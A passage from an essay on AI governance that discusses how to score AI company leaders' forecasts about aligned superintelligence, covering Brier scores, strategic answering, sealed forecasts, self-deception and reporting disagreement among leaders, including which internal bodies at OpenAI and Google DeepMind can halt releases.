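Nobody can score a forecast about superintelligence in time for the score to be useful, but leaders could make many smaller forecasts along the way about audits, incidents and research results. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a leader gave each of five safety results a 90% chance and three came about, his score would be (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5, or 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, but fifty would show fairly clearly whether he was overconfident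 about his company's safety work. They would be a less reliable guide to his judgement about superintelligence, because superintelligence may fail in new ways.

### What no procedure can settle

Leaders may answer strategically when asked how likely they are to produce aligned superintelligence. A low probability would invite regulation, and a high one might look negligent in court after an accident. Bets, which economists often recommend for finding out what people believe, work badly here because nobody could collect their winnings if humans went extinct. Leaders could instead give sealed forecasts to an outside body, which would publish them after a few years. This would remove some of the pressure to please an audience, although a careful executive would still worry about the forecast being used in court.

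Self-deception is harder to deal with, because every method that relies on the consequences of lying assumes that the speaker knows the truth. An executive who has talked himself into optimism can testify to it under oath without committing perjury. The procedure would then correctly show that he expects success. His record on smaller forecasts might show that he shouldn't, as might the estimates of colleagues who see the same results and have less to lose, though most of them own shares too.

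Asking what a company expects can be misleading when its leaders disagree. If three leaders put the chance of success at 90%, 60% and 20%, the average is about 57%, but saying "the company expects to succeed" would hide the one who expects to fail. It is better to report each leader's view and say who can decide to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, so the leaders' expectations matter more than the group's. Reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.
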